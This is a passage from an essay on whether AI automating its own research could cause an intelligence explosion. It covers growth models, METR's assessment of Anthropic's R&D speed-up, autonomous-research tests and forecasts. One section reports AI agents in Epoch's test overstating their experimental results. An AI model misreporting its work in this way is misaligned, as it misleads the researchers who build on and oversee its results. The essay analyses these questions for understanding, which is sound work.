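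A little evidence now exists on whether more thinking can get more out of the same compute. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments and scores them by a "compute multiplier". The score of Claude Opus 5.0, an Anthropic model, rose as it generated more text while working. In one setting, the software did not let the model sit idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would justify stopping a run early, which is very much what Eth and Davidson had in mind. But the extra thinking also needs chips, which a laboratory with a fixed stock must take from other work.

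Chips may not be what limits weaker research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent eight much faster graphics processors and had it repeat eight research projects. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent struggled to design good experiments, and faster hardware didn't help with that. Chips may become a noticeable bottleneck only once AI systems are good enough researchers to use them well.

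The second practical problem is that training each new model takes time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts the longest training runs at three months or more. A laboratory that had to wait three months for each new generation could produce only four a year, however fast its researchers thought.

Eth and Davidson answer that the length of a training run is largely a choice. If a run takes two months and researchers make training thirty times more efficient, the laboratory could use a factor of three to finish in twenty days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model better. It could also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

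That seems right for the first few rounds. But shortening the runs loses some of the improvement each time, and nobody has shown how much developers can shorten the largest ones without reducing quality.

Data may run short as well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a forecast that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have got round this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a computer can often check whether a change made training cheaper, but it suits biology much less, because many answers have to come from studying living things.

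### How quick and how big

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate what would happen if none of these limits stopped the process immediately. They start from the day a company has AI that can replace each of its researchers with thirty equally capable copies, each thinking thirty times as fast as a human. They hold compute constant from then on and assume people never pause the work to check its safety or to catch up.

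Three quantities largely determine the result:

- **The initial speed-up.** How much faster does software improve as soon as the company puts this AI to work? They use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, *r*.** Does progress then accelerate or slow down? Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** How much more efficient can AI training become before no further improvement is possible? They assume a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion, or 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

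They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, the company made more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten. It made the same gains in under four months in about 40 per cent and 10 per cent of runs. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, and ChatGPT.

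These figures count progress from better software and bigger computers together, at the rate of recent years. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years' progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. They also tried a version in which the company has to shorten its training runs as progress speeds up, and the results hardly changed.

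They trust their estimate of the distance to the limits less than any other input. They estimate that a human learns with about 10^24 calculations over thirty years, and suppose that the first AI able to do all the research would need about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude, and they widen this to a range of two to six.

They then ask how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. A person sees little data for the size of their brain, spends only part of the day learning anything relevant, and can't copy what a colleague knows. Multiplying their guesses for these and similar factors gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They found the top of that range extreme and worried about counting some gains twice, so they lowered the top to 10. By comparison, the largest gain they cite in that analysis is a hundredfold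 improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

Their estimate of *r* depends on the same kind of judgement as Eth and Davidson's. They began with 1.4, a figure from image recognition, raised it to 4 and then lowered it to 1.2, partly because they expect returns to worsen over time.

The most important assumption here is Davidson and Houlden's choice to set the elasticity between thinking and compute at exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine that number. With the manufacturing figure, the equal-weights formula caps progress at about 5.7 times its earlier pace, so six years of software improvement couldn't fit into one. The 60 per cent figure is a reasonable guess about what happens if compute is not a hard limit, and Davidson and Houlden themselves call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

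### Computer networks and water networks

Even if AI research ran ten times faster, the rest of the world might not speed up as much. Bruce Sterling made this point in 2004, observing that computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks hadn't. Economists have since stated it more precisely.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether progress in computing was about to make the whole economy grow ever faster. The answer again depends on substitution, this time between information and everything else. Growth can keep accelerating if cheap computing can replace ordinary labour and equipment and people are happy to spend a growing share of their income on what computers produce, but not if people still need food, houses and pipes, which computing can't replace.

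Nordhaus worked out how an approaching singularity should show up in economic statistics. For instance, productivity growth should speed up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and the exceptions pointed to a date many decades away. That was a sensible reading of the American economy before ChatGPT, but his tests would detect a feedback loop inside a few laboratories only after it had changed the economy.

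Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why one very productive industry may not speed up all the others. They describe production as a chain of tasks that all have to happen. When machines make some tasks cheap, those tasks take a smaller share of spending, and tasks that improve slowly take a larger one. Farming, for example, is now a small part of rich economies because it has become so much more productive. Unless machines can do everything, the tasks that improve slowly hold back growth.

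The same argument applies inside a laboratory, but in Tadepalli's model progress can accelerate even though machines never take over all of AI research, as long as the part that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Suppose that AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, in unlimited quantity. If every task is strictly necessary, research runs at most ten times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. With the moderate elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. The remaining tasks could therefore be either a severe obstacle or a mild one. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu.

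Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world slowly. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last of these takes decades. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and routines around electric motors before electricity raised productivity much. In areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly, and they think this is right.

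Recent evidence from businesses supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

One reply is that clever enough machines would remove the obstacles themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a forecast that automated engineers would end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks". Perhaps they would, but Sterling complained about this kind of plot coupon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is fairly optimistic about automated research, notes that artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data, and that the benefit of extra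 compute depends on the field. For example, a better model of a disease doesn't shorten a five-year trial to one year.

A stronger reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for society. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory the day it finishes training, without persuading a hospital or a regulator. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their models by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce most of the economic value. The narrow capabilities could accelerate by themselves, in which case computers might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and games while progress elsewhere remained slow.

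Slow adoption isn't always reassuring. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. The slow rollout of vaccines would then make faster virus design more dangerous.

Sterling's remark is a better guide to how fast the world will change than to how fast AI research will advance, because a software intelligence explosion would use chips and electricity that the laboratory already has.

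### Was hardware accelerating?

Sterling also wrote, in 2013, that computer hardware was not accelerating beyond all hope of control. He counted such acceleration among the missing symptoms of a singularity.

Sterling was looking at the wrong hardware when he wrote. Moore's law amounts to growth of about 41 per cent a year, but the compute used to train notable AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect from Epoch AI. That growth had then been going on for about three years, enough for at least a sixtyfold increase. Few people outside the field had reason to notice, because the systems were still small.

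The total supply of AI computing is growing quickly too. Epoch estimates that it increases about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Individual chips improve much more slowly, so much of the growth must come from companies making and buying more of them.

That partly justifies Sterling's wording. The growth is extremely fast but not beyond control, because it depends on factories that take years to build, on orders that somebody has to sign, and on a market in which one company, Nvidia, has an enormous share. These figures also show little sign of a runaway, since they describe steady exponential growth. Sterling's observation that the symptom was absent was therefore literally defensible, but it has aged badly because it would have led a reader in 2013 to think that nothing unusual was happening to computers.

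Hardware could also join the feedback loop. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists two loops besides the software one, in which AI helps to design better chips and to produce more of them. Both would be slower than the software loop, since each round has to pass through a factory. A financial loop already exists, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

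The largest training runs can't keep growing four- or fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold, because they would eventually need every chip in the world. Growth in training compute will have to slow before then, and software will have to provide more of the progress.

Whether software can do so depends partly on whether new algorithms work at any scale or only on ever larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is a model's capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, and after that they add nothing unless training compute increases. With *T* fixed at 100, for example, capability stops at 10,000, even if a million AI researchers keep improving the algorithms.

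## What has been measured inside AI companies

All of these models describe a laboratory that has automated its research, and no such laboratory exists yet. But AI companies now use their own systems heavily enough for people to look for early signs of the loop. In 2013 Bruce Sterling wrote that all the symptoms of a singularity were absent, but he had runaway hardware and self-aware machines in mind. The self-improvement reading predicts different symptoms, namely that AI systems do a growing share of AI research and that AI improves faster as a result.

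The words "because of it" matter, since progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had been left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models were driving it. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, a technique that people came up with. So a graph that bends upwards is not enough evidence on its own, and someone also has to find out whether people or AI did the research.

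Outsiders can't easily measure what happens inside AI companies, because the companies keep their newest models and internal records private. In the autumn of 2026, one company gave some outsiders access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

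The team held about fifteen interviews and saw a great deal of private data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic refused a few requests.

METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so speeding it up markedly would require a large increase in some other input. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

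The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", roughly those with a clear goal. METR is less sure what has happened to broader, vaguer work.

The central measurement uses an index of test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, as Clark describes it, scores models on more than forty benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

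That interval allows for noise in the data but not for every decision about how to analyse them. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied those decisions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

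The choice of scale is another problem, because an index of AI ability, like a chess rating, has no natural unit. If the index exaggerates gains at the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that models already get nearly everything right, which leaves less room to measure further improvement.

Including the newest models raises the estimate considerably. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for the same acceleration in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these models, whose training runs ended between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes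 that someone using only public models could still argue that Anthropic made one big jump and then continued at the old pace.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

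The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in the pace of research, not its share of the research itself. If the old pace is set at 1, the new pace is 2. If AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI is making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would be a remarkable effect for a tool to have on a whole company, but people are still indispensable.

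Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model estimated on average that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

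METR had been sceptical of such surveys for some time. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) objected to the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and their framing.

In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR measured how long experienced software developers took over real tasks with and without AI. It found that AI made the tasks take 19 per cent longer, with a range from 2 to 39 per cent. METR tried again with newer tools, but calls the new data only very weak evidence of how large any speed-up is (METR, 2026). It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who were running several AI agents at once. METR still thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

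In interviews, Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. They said it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they saw "signs of life" that it might soon. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" in *When AI builds itself*, its essay on the prospect of a system that designs its own successor. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to judge which goals are worth choosing.

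### The missing pages

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good reason to withhold them if the speed-up is real, but it was also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public.

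METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it all might still be unsure. The doubled pace is best treated as a careful judgement by competent observers, not as a result that others can reproduce.

The redactions are most harmful on the subject of bottlenecks. Economists who study the loop need to know whether a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Further progress also doesn't require a loop that keeps accelerating, since a company can keep progressing by buying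 more chips.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Anthropic also reported, in a securities filing of October 2026, that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This measure is attractive mainly because code is easy to count. But it doesn't show who decided what to write, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it.

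Anthropic had also said earlier that its contributors merged (accepted into the shared program) eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means each researcher must be getting more than twice as much done. The gain in research need not be eightfold, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

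Suppose, for example, that research depends equally on code and everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Output is then the square root of their product. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa states this assumption and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. Kwa also posted the note on LessWrong, where one reader described testing product ideas much faster with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

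Later figures cast more doubt on the assumption. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Under the same square-root rule, that would mean almost seven times the research, but METR put the whole company's acceleration at about two. The two quantities aren't quite comparable, but a gap that large suggests much of the extra code does little to improve the models. There is also some direct evidence about the quality of AI-written code. METR reported in a March 2026 update in its *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automatic test.

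Anthropic's other figure is closer to the first symptom. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It got these numbers from ratings by its own models.

Claude was the judge, and if it overestimates how much Claude does, the true share could be well below 26 per cent. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, though, and a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is hard to explain unless either the work or the judging changed a great deal. The figure also doesn't show what kind of research and development Claude led, which could be anything from a routine clean-up of data to the search for a new training method.

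### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company's statements about it have shifted. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate there was a speedup of just below two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

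KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

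Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast that affects what Anthropic must do, and a careful company would make it early. It does not prove that the loop has started.

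The finding also concerns only one company. Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of Google's thresholds for automated AI research, according to Google's documentation for the model, which the forecasting company FutureSearch cites. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI expects to have an AI researcher by March 2028, so OpenAI presumably doesn't think it has one now.

### Research without the researchers

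The figures from Anthropic describe people and AI systems working together. Two groups have tried taking the people away, and the results were poor.

Epoch AI published the more recent of these tests, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in October 2026. It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen, then measured what share of the human method's gain they achieved. For example, if the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, a model that reached 51 would get 10 per cent.

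OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, which made the task much easier, and they still didn't fully solve it.

Epoch's test bears on the loop more directly than a count of code does, because the loop depends on AI finding better training methods. The exaggerated write-ups matter too. A single false result wastes a little compute, but in a loop the next round of research builds on it. However, Epoch tested only one method, and a company can give its own agents far more computing power than an outside group can.

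Kirgis and colleagues had already tried in July to judge research that has no answer key, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Most tests of AI research use narrow tasks that a computer can score. The usual alternative is to submit an AI-written paper to a conference and see whether anonymous reviewers accept it, but reviewers are overworked and their decisions depend a good deal on luck.

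Kirgis and colleagues instead took two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, then had the papers' authors grade the agents' work. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results.

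Two papers is a small sample, and judges who have spent months on their own answer to a question may be hard to please with another, but it would be odd to dismiss them as unqualified. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same study from AI as Normal Technology, points out that AI companies mostly judge progress towards self-improvement by benchmarks on which success is easy to verify. METR acknowledges that its index has the same limitation.

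These findings don't contradict the doubled pace at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory will work twice as fast if machines do half of the job instantly and none of the other half. If that half is the engineering, Kirgis and colleagues would see agents that can build anything but discover very little, and METR would see a company whose research had doubled in speed. Anthropic's account of Claude as good at running experiments and weaker at choosing them is consistent with this explanation. The findings do cast doubt on the premise that AI can do all the work of AI research, including the parts that now need good researchers.

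### Why twice as fast is not yet a loop

If METR is right, though, and AI has caused most of the doubling, then AI is speeding up AI research. That is the first step in the self-improvement reading, but it doesn't show that the process can sustain itself.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is helpful here, because a chain reaction has a threshold. Imagine that Anthropic's staff, by their own efforts, make one unit of improvement every month. Each unit makes the AI a slightly better assistant, and that help produces a further *g* units. Those produce *g*² units, then *g*³, and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*):

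| Further improvement from each improvement (*g*) | Total progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit |

So research can run at twice its old speed when each improvement leads to only half of another on average. Without the staff, progress would gradually stop. Even a laboratory that had become ten times as fast would be below the threshold for sustaining its own progress. This crude model leaves out time, but it shows why the size of a speed-up is a poor test of whether a loop sustains itself.

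It also shows why the doubling is not very reassuring. If *g* was close to zero a few years ago and is now near 0.5, it has moved much of the way to 1 and may still be rising. When *g* is high, small changes have large effects. For example, going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total.

METR's measurement also doesn't meet the condition that a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock was not fixed. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but compute could still have been growing as fast as ever. The additional chips helped Anthropic make two years of progress in one, and nobody has measured what would have happened without them. The result therefore can't give a value for *r*, the returns to research.

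A series of measurements would be better evidence. If the loop is strengthening, the speed-up should grow with each generation of models, from a factor of 2 to perhaps 3 and then 5, without a matching increase in staff and chips. If AI is just a very good tool, the speed-up should level off, as the gain from a compiler does after it has compiled itself once. One year of data can't show which is happening. METR says some growth rates had risen again recently, and lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low. Reasons it may be too high include improvements in Anthropic's research that had nothing to do with AI, and the possibility that the company was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later year look fast.

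### The Riemann hypothesis

Two weeks after METR's assessment, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and many people thought this AI result more impressive than any index. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

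Alpöge had guided the approach but described a stage near the end when "Claude far outpaced me" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

This result answers the old objection that machines only recombine what people already know. Claude's textbook compiler left room for that objection, but no textbook contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The result also bears on Chalmers's worry that machines might get better at designing machines without getting better at anything else people care about, because developers improved their training methods and produced a model that was far better at mathematics.

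But the loop needs discoveries that feed back into AI research, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't make the next AI model any better or cheaper to train. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, in ways that AI research isn't. Bernhard Riemann chose the question 167 years ago, a computer can check a proof step by step, and nobody has to wait for experiments. An AI laboratory has to decide every week which questions are worth its chips and then wait for results, and a training method that works on a small model may still fail on a large one.

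Even a discovery about algorithms, which sounds much closer to AI research, may contribute nothing to the loop. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard methods take time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could do substantially better. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted that assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The proof came from an internal Anthropic model, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

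That is a major theoretical result, but for a list of a trillion numbers it would reduce the work by a factor of a trillion to the power 0.0008, or about 2 per cent, before counting any extra overhead in the new method. A laboratory would benefit more from a trick that made training 10 per cent cheaper. The model's mathematical results are a reason to take seriously the possibility that it could find such tricks, but someone would have to look at training costs to know whether it does.

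### What the forecasters expect

Most forecasts of automated AI research extend trends like these, and the forecasts have changed quickly. In February 2026 Kwa described a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, in which AI reaches 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. Part of Clark's evidence was the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. That length had grown from about thirty seconds in 2022 to about twelve hours in 2026.

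On 10 November the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

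The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

Those dates look like a disagreement of more than twenty years, but the two groups were forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
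|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, at METR | February 2026 | AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research needs no human involvement | at least 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | probably in 2027 |
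| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

The panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it for decades after AI had taken over AI research. The panel also assumed, when giving its dates, that the event happens this century. Someone could consistently expect automated AI researchers in 2027 and the panel's milestone in 2050 if they believed that the rest of the economy has slow bottlenecks of its own.

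The AI Futures Project doesn't believe that. Its second forecast, about virtually all tasks, is close enough to the panel's milestone to compare directly, and a median of 2050 is hard to reconcile with a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028. The panel answered half a year before METR published, which may explain part of the difference.

The recent forecasts are also less independent of one another than they look. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Anyone who shortened their forecast because of METR's assessment, and then again because other forecasters had shortened theirs, has counted the same evidence from redacted pages twice.

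Extrapolating from Anthropic's own figures raises the old problem that different curves can fit the same few points. Claude's share of the research rose from about 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 51 per cent in February 2027, while a standard S-shaped curve reaches 92 per cent. Neither curve allows for the chance that the last tenth of the work, such as deciding what to try next, is much harder than the rest. Mowshowitz quotes a more careful extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

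## Whether anyone would pay for it, and whether anyone could slow it

If Claude comes close to doing all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, investors and customers will have paid an enormous amount for it. Bruce Sterling thought in 2013 that nobody would pay for a singularity. It "has no business model", he wrote, and no major power group wanted to provoke one. His claim is about budgets and motives, unlike most claims about the singularity, so it is fairly easy to check thirteen years later.

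### The replies of January 2013

The futurist George Dvorsky replied in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* that there was "most absolutely a business model". He cited an AI researcher's estimate that moving from keyword search to machines that answer questions would be worth about a trillion dollars. He expected companies to want better assistants, and noted that Google had hired Kurzweil to help build a rival to Apple's Siri. He also expected that the Pentagon would not let other countries get a head start, and that scientists would keep going because they wanted to understand human thought. Dvorsky thought Sterling was wrong to look for self-aware machines.

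Dvorsky also quotes Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones*, who was "genuinely stonkered" by Sterling's answer. Drum wrote that if people never achieve true AI, it will be because the technology is beyond them: "It sure won't be because nobody's interested." He thought any singularity would grow out of ordinary AI, without anybody having a business model for it.

Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that Sterling's "optimism has little to do with reality". *Unknown Unknowns* (Marcus, 2013), his own answer to the same Edge question, had come close to the opposite of Sterling's "Be not afraid". He argued that people neglect risks that are vague and distant. By his informal estimate, the United States spent less than 1 per cent as much on studying the risks of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as on studying climate change. He still thought all three would probably do more good than harm.

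Dvorsky and Drum mainly argue that enough demand for the next product could lead to a singularity even if nobody wants one. One customer pays for a program that answers questions, another for one that writes code, and an AI company for one that runs experiments.

The argument was already more than twelve years old when Sterling wrote that the singularity had no business model. Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose "resistance" Sterling sympathised with, warned in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that a series of small advances, each sensible on its own, adds up to great power and great danger. Kurzweil, whom Sterling called the singularity's chief evangelist, answered Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He called the accelerating technologies "roads paved with gold" and said that giving them up would be "economic suicide" for people,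 companies and nations.

The weak point in the reply is that every step has to pay for itself, or investors have to expect it to. A company might make plenty of money from a coding assistant and then find that a system able to replace the company's researchers costs far more than it earns. Progress could then stop short of a singularity, even if customers were happy with the existing products.

### What the companies earn and what they want

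So far, customers and investors have kept paying. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, about twelve times the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. On 19 November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) adds that the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

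Companies are also paying to automate AI research, the step that matters most to the self-improvement version of the singularity argument. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that frontier AI companies "are racing to automate the development of AI." An AI company would be the first user of its own automated researcher, so it doesn't need outside customers for one.

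In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month. The name is poor evidence of what the task force will do, and it may end up working on defence against other people's AI. Still, the White House's choice of name makes it hard to say that no major power group cares about superintelligence.

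Sterling's claim about motive holds up better if you read it literally. Hardly anyone wants the runaway itself, and many of the people building AI fear it. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI advancement. Sterling was largely right about what people want, but he was wrong to infer from it what they would build. These companies are working towards something that many of their staff would like to be able to slow down.

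### If the money runs out

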